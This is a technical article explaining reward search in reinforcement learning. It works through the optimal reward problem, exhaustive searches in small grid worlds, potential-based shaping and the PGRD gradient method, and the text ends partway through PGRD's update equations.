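# Searching for reward functions in reinforcement learning: exhaustive search, policy gradients and nested optimisation, and what limits them

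## The designer's goal and the agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward function is the rule that turns situations into rewards. Usually a person writes it by hand, watches what the agent does with it, and rewrites it. In reward search, a program instead tries out reward functions and keeps the one that leads the agent to do best by the designer's own measure.

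Ordinary reinforcement learning does not distinguish between the reward an agent learns from and the designer's measure of success. Searching for reward functions depends on this distinction, because an agent sometimes achieves more of what the designer wants when it learns from a different reward.

### The basic terms, in a grid with food

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) uses a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls between the rows make each one a dead-end corridor that opens onto the left-hand column. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. The agent, a bird, can move north, south, east or west, or eat. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random.

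A *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the bird's square, whether the bird has just eaten, and where the worm lies, which makes at most 54 combinations. An *action* is one of the five things the bird can do. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, and a *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. With γ = 0.99, a worm eaten a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one eaten now.

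A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, provided those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. This condition easily fails. For example, if the bird could see the worm only when standing on it, its present view would not include which corridor ends it had just found empty, although that is evidence of where the worm can be.

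The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. *Q-learning* estimates Q-values from experience alone, without any knowledge of how the world works. Having taken action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, the agent applies the update

```
Q(s, a)  ←  (1 − α) Q(s, a)  +  α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]
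```

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a small share of the time it acts at random so as to go on exploring. Say that all Q-values start at zero, that α is 0.1 and that a worm is worth 1. The first worm raises the value of eating in that state to 0.1. The next time the bird steps onto that square with a worm there, the step itself gains 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. News of the food creeps backwards one square at a time, and a bird six moves away has nothing to go on for quite a while.

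*Policy gradient* methods optimise adjustable numbers in the policy itself. They follow the gradient of the expected return, which means working out how a small change in each number would alter the return and adjusting the numbers to increase it (Peters, 2010, *Policy gradient methods*).

An agent can also plan, if it has an *explicit model*: a table, formula or simulator that gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each next state. *Planning to depth d* means looking d steps ahead and no further:

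```
Q_d(s, a)  =  Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q_{d−1}(s′, a′) ],     Q_0 = 0
```

At depth 1 the bird considers only the reward of its next step. It never needs to look more than eight steps ahead: six moves from one outer corridor end to the other, one step to eat, and one on which it is satiated and the reward counts. From that distance, a bird that plans to depth 3 finds no reward in any direction, so all its actions tie at zero and it picks one at random.

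That bird is a *bounded agent*, one that cannot reach the best behaviour because its lifetime, planning depth, memory or model is limited. Nearly all practical agents are bounded.

### Two jobs for one reward

In standard practice, a single reward function both measures how well the agent has done and guides what it does, as Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. Separating these roles gives two functions. The *objective reward*, or fitness, is the designer's own fixed measure of how well the agent has done. The *guiding reward* is what the agent learns or plans from, and the designer is free to choose it. Sorg and colleagues call the usual assumption that the two are the same a confound, but they grant that it is a powerful simplification that a designer should not give up without a reason.

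Chess is the standard example of why an agent's reward might differ from the designer's goal, and of the risk in making it differ. A reward for winning comes only once a game, which is too rare to teach the agent much. Sorg suggests that an extra reward for taking the opponent's queen might help, even though capturing queens isn't the designer's goal. The textbook objection is that an agent with such a reward may learn to collect pieces and lose the game. Separating the objective reward from the guiding reward answers much of this objection. The objective reward still counts only wins, so a guiding reward that leads the agent to collect pieces and lose scores badly, and the designer or the search program rejects it.

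*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the same dilemma in current robotics. A reward that signals only whether the robot has completed the task matches the designer's intent but is often too sparse to learn from. Adding hints makes learning easier but can bias the agent towards behaviour the designer didn't intend.

A better guiding reward for the short-sighted bird might include a small bonus for any action it has not tried lately in its present state. The bird would then sweep the corridors systematically until a worm came within three steps. This bonus is an *intrinsic reward* because it rewards a behaviour, here exploring, that the objective reward does not. Sorg and colleagues tested this bonus, and they conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from it, since such an agent could maximise the objective reward directly. If that is right, the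 benefit of a separate guiding reward comes from the agent's limits and should shrink as agents improve.

### The optimal reward problem

The *optimal reward problem* is the problem of finding the guiding reward under which a given agent earns the most objective reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first posed it as a question about animals. Evolution selects for offspring, yet animals feel hunger, thirst and curiosity, and the paper treats these drives as guiding rewards that evolution found because they served fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula, here with slightly changed letters:

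```
R*  =  arg max    E            E                 [ F(h) ]
       R ∈ 𝓡     M ~ P    h ~ ⟨A(R), M⟩
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. F(h) is the objective reward earned over a whole lifetime h, such as the number of worms eaten. The lifetime h comes from running agent A, with guiding reward R, in environment M. Chance affects each lifetime, so the formula takes the expected value of F(h). It then averages over environments drawn from a distribution P, such as grids with food in different places. R* is the reward in the set 𝓡 that gives the highest average.

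The agent A is part of the problem, so changing its learning rate or planning depth may change which reward is best. The discount factor also belongs to the agent and does not enter F, so a worm late in life counts as much as an early one, however steeply the bird discounts. The distribution over environments is only a convenience. Sorg uses a single environment and notes that the problem is the same, because many environments can be treated as one that begins with a random choice among them.

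The designer must also choose 𝓡. The set of all functions from histories to numbers is too large to search, so in practice the designer fixes a family of rewards and searches over the numbers that specify a member. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) write these *reward parameters* as a vector θ, and the guiding reward as R(· ; θ). The curious bird's reward has two parameters, a weight on eating and a weight on doing what it has not done lately. Setting the second weight to zero gives back the objective reward.

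The definition guarantees only that, if 𝓡 contains the objective reward, the best reward in 𝓡 does at least as well as the objective reward, because the maximum over a set is never lower than the value of any member. This does not show how large the gain is or how to find R*. Singh and colleagues call finding the true optimum usually intractable and settle for a good reward.

Looking for one takes two searches, one inside the other:

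```
repeat                                          # outer loop
    propose a candidate reward R from the set 𝓡
    for i = 1 to N
        draw an environment M_i and start a fresh agent
        for each step of the agent's lifetime   # inner loop
            the agent acts, receives R, and learns or plans
        F_i = objective reward earned in that lifetime
    score(R) = average of F_1, ..., F_N
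until the budget runs out
return the candidate with the highest score
```

The *inner loop* is ordinary reinforcement learning under one guiding reward. The *outer loop* changes the guiding reward based on the objective reward that the agent earned in the inner loop. Each guiding reward it tries is a *candidate reward*. Singh and colleagues add a further layer by running every candidate with a range of learning rates and exploration rates and keeping its best score, so that a good reward is not rejected merely because the learning rate did not suit it.

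Singh and colleagues expect the outer loop to capture what holds across all the environments, for example that food is in boxes and that the agent must open them. The inner loop has to learn where the boxes are in each grid.

Search methods differ mainly in how they propose the next candidate reward. A program can go through a list, follow a gradient, mutate and recombine earlier rewards, or ask a language model to write new reward code based on the results of the last attempt. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the language-model version as the same cycle of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating it and revising. Some methods change the reward during a single agent's lifetime, so the search loop and the learning loop run at the same time. In the plain nested version, testing a thousand candidates for a hundred lifetimes each, with ten thousand steps per lifetime,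 takes a billion steps.

### A known goal, not an inferred one

Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning also produce reward functions, and readers often confuse them with reward search. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes the behaviour is optimal and characterises the set of all rewards that would make it so. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) is motivated by tasks like driving, which people can demonstrate even though they would struggle to write down how the things they care about trade off. Preference learning fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of behaviours.

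Both fields try to infer a goal that nobody has written down from what people do or choose. In the optimal reward problem, the designer knows the goal and can measure it, for example by counting the worms a bird gets. The designer doesn't know which guiding reward will lead that particular bird to get the most worms.

So reward search can't correct a badly stated goal, because it finds the guiding reward that best serves the goal as stated. Sorg gives the example of a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder because the reward didn't penalise that. He sets this problem aside and assumes that designers understand their own preferences.

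### Shaping rewards

Long before anyone posed the optimal reward problem, designers were adding terms to rewards to help agents learn, and these often caused unwanted behaviour. Sorg recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for moving towards the goal. The agent rode in circles until they also penalised moving away from the goal.

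Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that rules this out. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets out their method, the designer chooses a potential Φ(s), one number for each state, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

```
γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

This is a *shaping reward*, an added reward designed to leave the best policy unchanged. In the grid, let Φ be six minus the number of moves to the worm, and let γ be 0.99. A bird that goes from five moves away to four gains 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. If it steps back, it gets 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01, so going back and forth loses 0.03 each time. Along any endless path, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ of the starting state, because each Φ(s′) cancels against the next step's Φ(s). The shaping reward therefore changes the total for every policy from that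 state by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Wiewiora showed that a Q-learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). The two behave identically under nearly all the usual rules for picking actions. Shaping rewards in effect change where learning starts, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their influence fades as learning goes on.

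The guarantee that shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged is a real restriction for a bounded agent, which may never reach that policy. The guarantee also doesn't depend on what the agent can do. A bird that cannot see the worm from a distance needs a reason to keep exploring all its life, and shaping rewards are designed to avoid such lasting changes in behaviour. The set 𝓡 may contain shaping rewards, and one of them may be the best choice for some agents, but it may also contain rewards that permanently change the agent's behaviour.

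### The claim under test

Singh and colleagues, who framed the problem, said they were not concerned with the efficiency of their search. Sorg and colleagues later called their own group's exhaustive searches inefficient, and Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) observed in *Strong Mitigation* that the results up to then showed only that better rewards exist, not what it takes to find them. Together, these admissions suggest that reward search works on toy problems such as the bird's grid but is impractical elsewhere, either because learning separately with every candidate takes too much computation or because the search needs an explicit model or a simulator that can replay the agent's life thousands of times.

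## Exhaustive search: how a different reward can help a limited agent

The simplest outer loop is an exhaustive search. The designer lists a finite set of candidate rewards, runs the inner loop with each, and keeps the one whose agents earned the most objective reward. This is slow, but the outcome doesn't depend on a clever search method, so it is a good way to find out whether better guiding rewards exist. Singh and colleagues used it for that purpose in two small grid worlds in 2009. A 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues reported one of them in more detail and added a third.

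### Hungry-Thirsty: water that earns nothing

The first world, Hungry-Thirsty, is a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner has an endless supply of food and another an endless supply of water, and these corners change from one lifetime to the next. The agent can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating removes hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not raise fitness directly, but eating has no effect while the agent is thirsty.

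The agent is a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99, and its Q-values start at random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001. Its guiding reward is a table with four entries, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and each entry lies between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such tables, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This one won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
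| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry for most of its life, so the upper row matters most. There, thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Singh and colleagues call this difference the thirst penalty and plotted the highest fitness that any candidate reached at each size of penalty. Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst had a positive thirst penalty, and fitness peaked at 0.04. With larger penalties, the agents were free of thirst for much more of their lives but ate too rarely. With the winning reward, the agents learned to go back and forth between food and water. The reward table doesn't specify where the corners are, so each agent had to learn the route.

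People find it hard to write this table by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts design rewards and found that they typically weighed how good each situation was by itself, although the agent learns from the sum of rewards over time. That habit would miss choices like the lower row of the winning table, which gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty. Those situations are so rare, however, that the two numbers may hardly matter. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same world to test eleven practitioners on choosing between ready-made rewards. When the practitioners also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with a person's ranking of behaviours, their rate of picking one that worked rose by 41%.

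To judge the winner, Singh and colleagues compared it with *fitness-based* rewards, which have one value for situations that count towards fitness and another for all the rest. In a *simple* fitness-based reward, the second value is zero. The best simple one did very badly in Hungry-Thirsty, which Singh and colleagues put down to the starting Q-values. Suppose that each hungry step gives a reward of −0.01. An agent that stayed hungry for ever would have a return of −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, so its starting Q-values, which are near zero, are too optimistic. When the agent tries an action, that action's Q-value falls, which leaves untried actions with the highest Q-values, so the agent tries those next. If hungry steps give zero reward, the Q-values don't fall in this way, and the agent depends mostly on its occasional random moves to find anything.

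### Boxes: a reward for opening things

The Boxes world uses the same six-by-six grid, but with boxes in two of the four corners, which makes six possible environments. The agent can move, open a box and eat. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step and then fully open, and an open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes once the box is fully open. To eat, the agent must therefore find a closed box, open it, and eat on the next step. It is then fed for one step, and its fitness rises by one.

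The guiding reward depends on whether the agent is hungry and on the state of the two boxes, and it ignores where the agent is. Only seven combinations can occur, so the table has seven entries. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 tables under two conditions. In the constant condition, closed boxes contain food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the step condition a lifetime has 20,000 steps, and there is no food at all in the first half. They averaged fitness over 200 sampled environments. These are the winning rewards and, for comparison, the best fitness-based ones:

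| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
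| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The half-open rows show the main result. In the constant condition, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, even before it has eaten anything. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is −0.01, but the agent still prefers it because the reward in every other hungry situation is −0.05. Agents with this reward spend the foodless half of their lives opening boxes, which Singh and colleagues compare to play. When food appears at step 10,000, their fitness immediately starts to rise at a nearly constant rate. The fitness-based reward is the same in every hungry situation, so until food appears it gives the agent no reason to prefer opening a box to standing still. Agents with the fitness-based reward start learning what boxes are for at step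 10,000, and their fitness rises slowly at first.

The winning rewards are also higher when the agent eats while the other box is open. An agent that stays at one box seldom gets this extra reward, because the other box soon closes and stays closed until the agent opens it. Agents with these rewards run back and forth between the boxes. If the walk takes eight steps, and opening and eating take two, the first box has about eighteen steps to close before the agent returns, and the probability that it closes in that time is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stay near one box and wait for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. Agents with some of the other candidate rewards kept both boxes open more of the time than agents with the winning reward did, but they often didn't stop to eat.

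Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that going between the boxes would work better than waiting at one, and they designed the foodless first half to favour agents that practise early. The experiment therefore shows that such rewards exist in a world built to have them, but it does not show how often they exist elsewhere.

### A bird trapped by its own model

The third world is the grid with three corridors and a worm, except that the bird now sees the worm only when standing on it. The bird's planning depth is not limited, and after every step it plans on its model until the Q-values stop changing. It is limited by what it treats as a state, which includes only its square, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on the square. It has no record of which corridor ends it has just found empty.

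The bird learns its model by counting. If it has taken action a in state s ten times and landed in s′ on four of them, the model gives that move a probability of 0.4. Until it has tried an action, it assumes that the action changes nothing. The guiding reward has two parts:

```
R(s, a)  =  β_F · fed(s)  +  β_c · [ 1 − 1 / c(s, a) ]
```

Here fed(s) is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c(s, a) is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The second part is close to 1 for an action the bird has long neglected and small for one it has just repeated. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any plan, so only their ratio and signs matter. Singh and colleagues therefore searched over points on a circle, more finely where it seemed worthwhile, and tested zero weights separately. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200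 environments, they found:

| Guiding reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird that learned from the designer's goal did far worse than a bird with no goal. Singh and colleagues explain that its model predicts food wherever the bird has found food before. The counting rule shows how these predictions trap the bird.

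Suppose the bird wanders until it finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. It has stepped into that end square once and found a worm, so its model gives that step a probability of 1 of leading to a worm. The bird eats, and the next worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird steps out and back in, finds nothing, and the estimate falls to 1/2. After the next attempts it falls to 1/3, then 1/4, but it never reaches zero, and the bird's model contains no better option. The model treats an action the bird has never tried as standing still, so in the plan such an action only delays the expected worm by one step, which multiplies the worm's value by 0.99. The bird therefore goes in and out of the top corridor for the rest of its life, even though that is the one place where no worm can appear until it has eaten somewhere else.

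The second part of the reward breaks this loop. Under the best weights, an action the bird last took two steps ago earns 0.989 × 1/2, or about 0.49, and one it has not taken for a hundred steps earns about 0.98. The difference is more than three times the 0.147 a meal earns, so the bird soon earns more by visiting neglected squares than by going in and out of the same one. The bonus never runs out, because it grows again for any action the bird stops taking. The bird therefore sweeps the corridors one after another. It still needs the small weight on eating, because without it the bird would usually walk away from a worm it had found.

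The bird with the best reward ate about 376 times as many worms as the bird with the fitness-based reward, but that ratio is so large mostly because the second bird gets trapped and eats almost nothing. The best reward led to a little under seven times as many worms as random action. Sorg and colleagues added a more demanding comparison, in runs of 200,000 steps, with a bird that remembers which corridor ends it has found empty and plans with that knowledge. That bird ate 0.1153 worms per step. The bird with the best reward ate 0.0745, about 65% as many, and a bird acting at random ate 0.0060.

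Some of this gain comes from extra memory. To compute c(s, a), the bird has to store when it last took each action in each state, which its state leaves out. The designer could have put such information into the state instead, but that would enlarge the state space and require more planning. Putting it into the reward lets it influence behaviour with less planning.

### The argument from limited agents

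Sorg and colleagues turned these results into a general argument:

1. The set of candidates contains the objective reward, so the best candidate does at least as well as the objective reward.
2. An agent without limits gains nothing from any other reward.
3. Real agents have limits.
4. Real agents may therefore gain from a different reward, and with the best candidate they cannot lose.

The first premise is true by definition, but only for the candidate that is actually best. A search that scores candidates from a finite number of noisy lifetimes can pick the wrong one.

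The second premise was a conjecture in the 2010 paper. In his dissertation a year later, Sorg derived it from the definition of an unlimited agent. The designer of such an agent can give it any rule that chooses actions based on the history so far. One of those rules earns as much objective reward as any behaviour can, so a different reward cannot improve the result.

An experiment with planning depth supports this. Sorg and colleagues gave the bird back its view of the worm and let it plan between 0 and 9 steps ahead. They searched for the best reward separately at each depth, using runs of 10,000 steps, and then tested each winner on runs of 200,000 steps. The second test matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. At depths 8 and 9, the bird can see every worm in its plans, and no reward beat the objective one. At the depths in between, rewarding neglected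 actions helped a lot, sometimes as much as letting the bird plan two steps further ahead.

The gain was also zero at depth 0, because a bird that doesn't plan acts at random under every reward. An agent must therefore be limited to gain from a different reward, but being limited doesn't guarantee a gain. Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit to be largest for agents between helpless and unlimited.

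Another objection is that the argument compares two rewards for the same agent, when a designer with time to spare could improve the agent instead. A fair comparison would test the searched reward against an agent that learns from the objective reward and whose other settings the designer has chosen as well as possible. Sorg and colleagues accept this in principle, but they call finding such an agent intractable and use ordinary settings. Those settings matter for the trapped bird. Random movement alone finds 60 worms in a lifetime, so a bird with the fitness-based reward that occasionally moved at random would very probably have escaped its corridor.

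Sorg and colleagues' experiment with the *acrobot* is less open to this objection, because the acrobot is a standard textbook task that they didn't design. An arm with two links hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent must swing the tip above a line by applying torque only at the joint between the links. The objective reward is the negative of the number of steps needed to do this fifty times. The agent is a Q-learner that divides each of four continuous quantities (two angles and two speeds) into k intervals. The candidate rewards combined a constant with a weight on the height of the tip, and the best was roughly the height minus 0.1 for every k. It improved learning at every k they tried except 2, where the agent's representation of the arm was too coarse for it to make use of height. For many values of k, changing the reward also helped more than changing k did.

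The best reward depends on how the agent is limited. In one of Sorg and colleagues' grids, the two middle squares form a dark room, and the agent can't tell them apart. Its model predicts that if it enters on one side, it will sometimes come out on the other, so under the objective reward it keeps walking in and out on the same side. The best reward heavily penalises places where the model has recently predicted badly, with a weight of −0.963. Agents with this reward take the longer route around the room and eat 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the objective reward. The best possible agent that avoids the dark room eats 0.0903.

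A short lifetime also limits an agent. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish is worth 1, but to eat a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Agents take about 12,000 steps to learn this. Sorg searched for the best reward function separately for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best function rewards eating worms and punishes eating fish, which reverses the designer's preference. Agents with such a lifetime could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, and the penalty keeps them from trying. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best function rewards eating fish and punishes eating worms. Agents that learn from the objective reward take up fishing only when their lifetimes reach about 40,000 steps.

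### Whether this is only shaping

Part of the gain from these searches comes from rediscovering shaping rewards. Wiewiora's proof that shaping amounts to choosing the initial Q-values makes it possible to identify that part.

Wiewiora compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. The first gets shaping rewards from a potential Φ and starts with Q-values Q₀. The second gets no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀ + Φ. Suppose that experience has so far changed both tables by the same amounts, Δ. This holds at the beginning, when Δ is zero everywhere. Each learner now takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in s′, and corrects its table by α times an error:

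```
first:    r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b [ Q₀(s′,b) + Δ(s′,b) ]  −  Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

second:   r + γ max_b [ Q₀(s′,b) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′,b) ]  −  Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a)
```

Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so we can move it outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at this step and, by induction, at every step. Within any one state, the second learner's Q-values are all higher than the first's by the same amount, Φ(s). The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values, so the two learners act alike.

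If the potential is 1 in every state and γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 on every step. A Q-learner that loses 0.01 per step therefore behaves exactly like one that loses nothing and starts with all its Q-values higher by 1. The best fitness-based reward in the step condition of the Boxes world gives 0.5 for being fed and −0.01 otherwise. This is equivalent to giving 0.51 for being fed and 0 otherwise, with starting values raised by 1. The advantage of small negative rewards over the simple fitness-based kind therefore comes from starting values, and shaping provides all of it. This advantage can be large. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time until it first gets there grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic worlds, optimistic starting values keep that growth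 polynomial.

But the rewards that won the searches also beat the best fitness-based rewards, and Singh and colleagues give two reasons why shaping can't explain this. First, the influence of a shaping reward fades. In the step condition, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have to keep working for 10,000 steps without food, or the agent would lose the habit just before it became useful. Second, the agents' lives are generally too short for them to reach the best policy, so it helps them little that shaping preserves that policy. Singh and colleagues grant that with enough time, an unchanging environment and a suitable learner, a simple fitness-based reward would lead to the best policy. But fitness is a total over the whole lifetime, and it usually depends more on how fast the agent learns than on the policy it would eventually reach.

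Their reply is strongest for the trapped bird. The guarantee for shaping rewards holds in every Markov decision process, including the bird's false model. The bird plans on that model until its Q-values converge, so a shaping reward based on what it observes does not change its best plan, and it would keep visiting the empty corridor.

Fish-or-Bait gives a second clear case, a reward that makes eating worms better than fishing when the designer ranks them the other way round. This reward cannot be the objective reward plus a shaping reward, because Muslimani and colleagues proved that, over an infinite horizon, shaping preserves the whole ranking of behaviours that share the same distribution of starting states, not just the best one. Ng, Harada and Russell had already shown in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which introduced the guarantee, that apart from rescaling, no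 other kind of change to the reward is safe in every environment. A designer who searches outside the shaping family gives up that protection and relies on the objective reward to reject bad candidates.

The result from the Boxes world is less clear, because Singh and colleagues compared their winning reward with fitness-based rewards but not with the best shaping reward that depends on the state of the boxes. It is unknown how much of the winning reward's advantage that shaping reward would also have had.

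### How the list of candidates grows

Singh and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their aim was to show that the framework is general and what kinds of reward it produces. They did not offer these searches as a practical method. A footnote in their 2009 paper gives the same reason for searching exhaustively and adds that the space of rewards has structure, which they meant to exploit later. For example, fitness is high only when the thirst penalty is in a narrow range around 0.04, so a method that moved towards better values could skip most of the list.

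Without such a method, the cost grows very fast. If a reward table has n entries and the designer allows L levels for each, there are Lⁿ candidates:

| Entries | 5 levels each | 39 levels each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 59,319 |
| 4 | 625 | 2.3 million |
| 7 | 78,125 | 137 billion |
| 12 | 244 million | about 10¹⁹ |

Sorg could try 39 levels per entry in Fish-or-Bait because that table has only three entries. The 3,240 candidates for Hungry-Thirsty correspond to between seven and eight levels for each of four entries, and the 54,000 for the Boxes world to fewer than five for each of seven. If the Boxes reward had also depended on which of the 36 squares the agent was on, its table could have had up to 252 entries. Even with two levels per entry, that would make about 7 × 10⁷⁵ candidates, each of which would have to be tested on its own set of lifetimes.

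With so few levels, it matters where they are placed. An even grid from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 has 21 levels but doesn't include a thirst penalty of 0.04. Singh and colleagues chose their levels from experience with earlier runs in the Boxes world, and Sorg arrived at his after several rounds of the experiment, so people had done part of the search before the program started.

The foraging experiment avoided this growth by describing the reward with two weights instead of a table. The number of weights doesn't increase with the number of states, so the same family of rewards would fit a much larger grid. But the designer must guess which features are worth weighting. Singh and colleagues included the bonus for neglected actions because they expected the bird to need systematic exploration, and the search only determined the bonus's size.

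In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) concluded that the exhaustive search in the founding paper, which Singh had co-written, "does not scale". Researchers have kept the framework and the test worlds but replaced the search. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) uses both Hungry-Thirsty and a foraging grid as benchmarks for learned rewards, and *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) samples a space of twelve reward parameters rather than enumerating it. The first replacements came in 2010, when Niekum used genetic programming and Sorg and colleagues adjusted the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's single lifetime.

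## Gradient ascent on the reward of a planning agent

In an exhaustive search, each lifetime produces one score for the candidate reward the agent used, and a designer can't tell from that score which way to change the reward. Sorg and colleagues worked out the direction of improvement from the agent's planning. Their algorithm, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), adjusts the reward parameters slightly after every step, so an agent can improve its guiding reward during its only lifetime. To their knowledge, no earlier algorithm did this.

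A planner uses a reward function and a model of the world to compute what to do. If the model and the planning depth stay the same, the agent's behaviour depends only on the reward function, so the parameters of the reward function also determine the policy. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters to increase the return, and PGRD applies these methods to the reward parameters. The inner loop plans before each action, and the outer loop makes one small change to the reward parameters after each action.

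### From reward parameters to action probabilities

At each step the agent observes o and scores every action by planning to depth d:

```
Q_0(o, a)  =  R(o, a; θ)
Q_d(o, a)  =  R(o, a; θ)  +  γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b)
```

T is the model and θ holds the reward parameters. Depth 0 already includes the reward for the next action, so a bird that plans to depth d here looks as far ahead as one that plans to depth d + 1 in the group's exhaustive searches. The reward can also depend on what the agent remembers, such as how long ago it visited a square, and the agent treats that memory as fixed while it plans.

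If the agent always took the action with the highest score, a small change in θ would usually change nothing and occasionally flip the choice altogether, which leaves no useful gradient. The agent therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that rise smoothly with the scores. This is the *soft-max* policy:

```
μ(a)  =  exp( τ Q_d(o, a) )  /  Σ_b exp( τ Q_d(o, b) )
```

The temperature factor τ sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. At τ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and with a large τ the agent nearly always takes the best one. The relative change in an action's probability as θ changes is

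```
∇μ(a) / μ(a)  =  τ [ ∇Q_d(o, a)  −  Σ_b μ(b) ∇Q_d(o, b) ]
```

The 2010 paper omits the weights μ(b) from this formula, but Sorg includes them in his dissertation, and the method needs them.

That leaves the gradient of the planned scores, where the maximum in the recursion causes difficulty. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper they first presented in 2007, had already solved this problem for another purpose. They wanted a reward whose optimal policy would match an expert's behaviour. They proved that the gradient exists for almost every θ and that a program can compute it by a recursion that closely resembles planning:

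```
∇Q_0(o, a)  =  ∇R(o, a; θ)
∇Q_d(o, a)  =  ∇R(o, a; θ)  +  γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*)
```

Here b* is the action with the highest score Q_{d−1} in o′. If two actions tie for the highest score, the gradient doesn't exist, but picking either one still gives a usable direction.

In all of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = θ · φ(o, a), so the gradient of R is the feature vector φ(o, a). The k-th entry of ∇Q_d is therefore the discounted amount of feature k that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its plan. The agent computes these totals in the same pass as its scores, and the extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

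After each action, the agent receives objective reward r and makes two updates:

```
z  ←  β z  +  ∇μ(a) / μ(a)
θ  ←  θ  +  α ( r z  −  λ θ )
```

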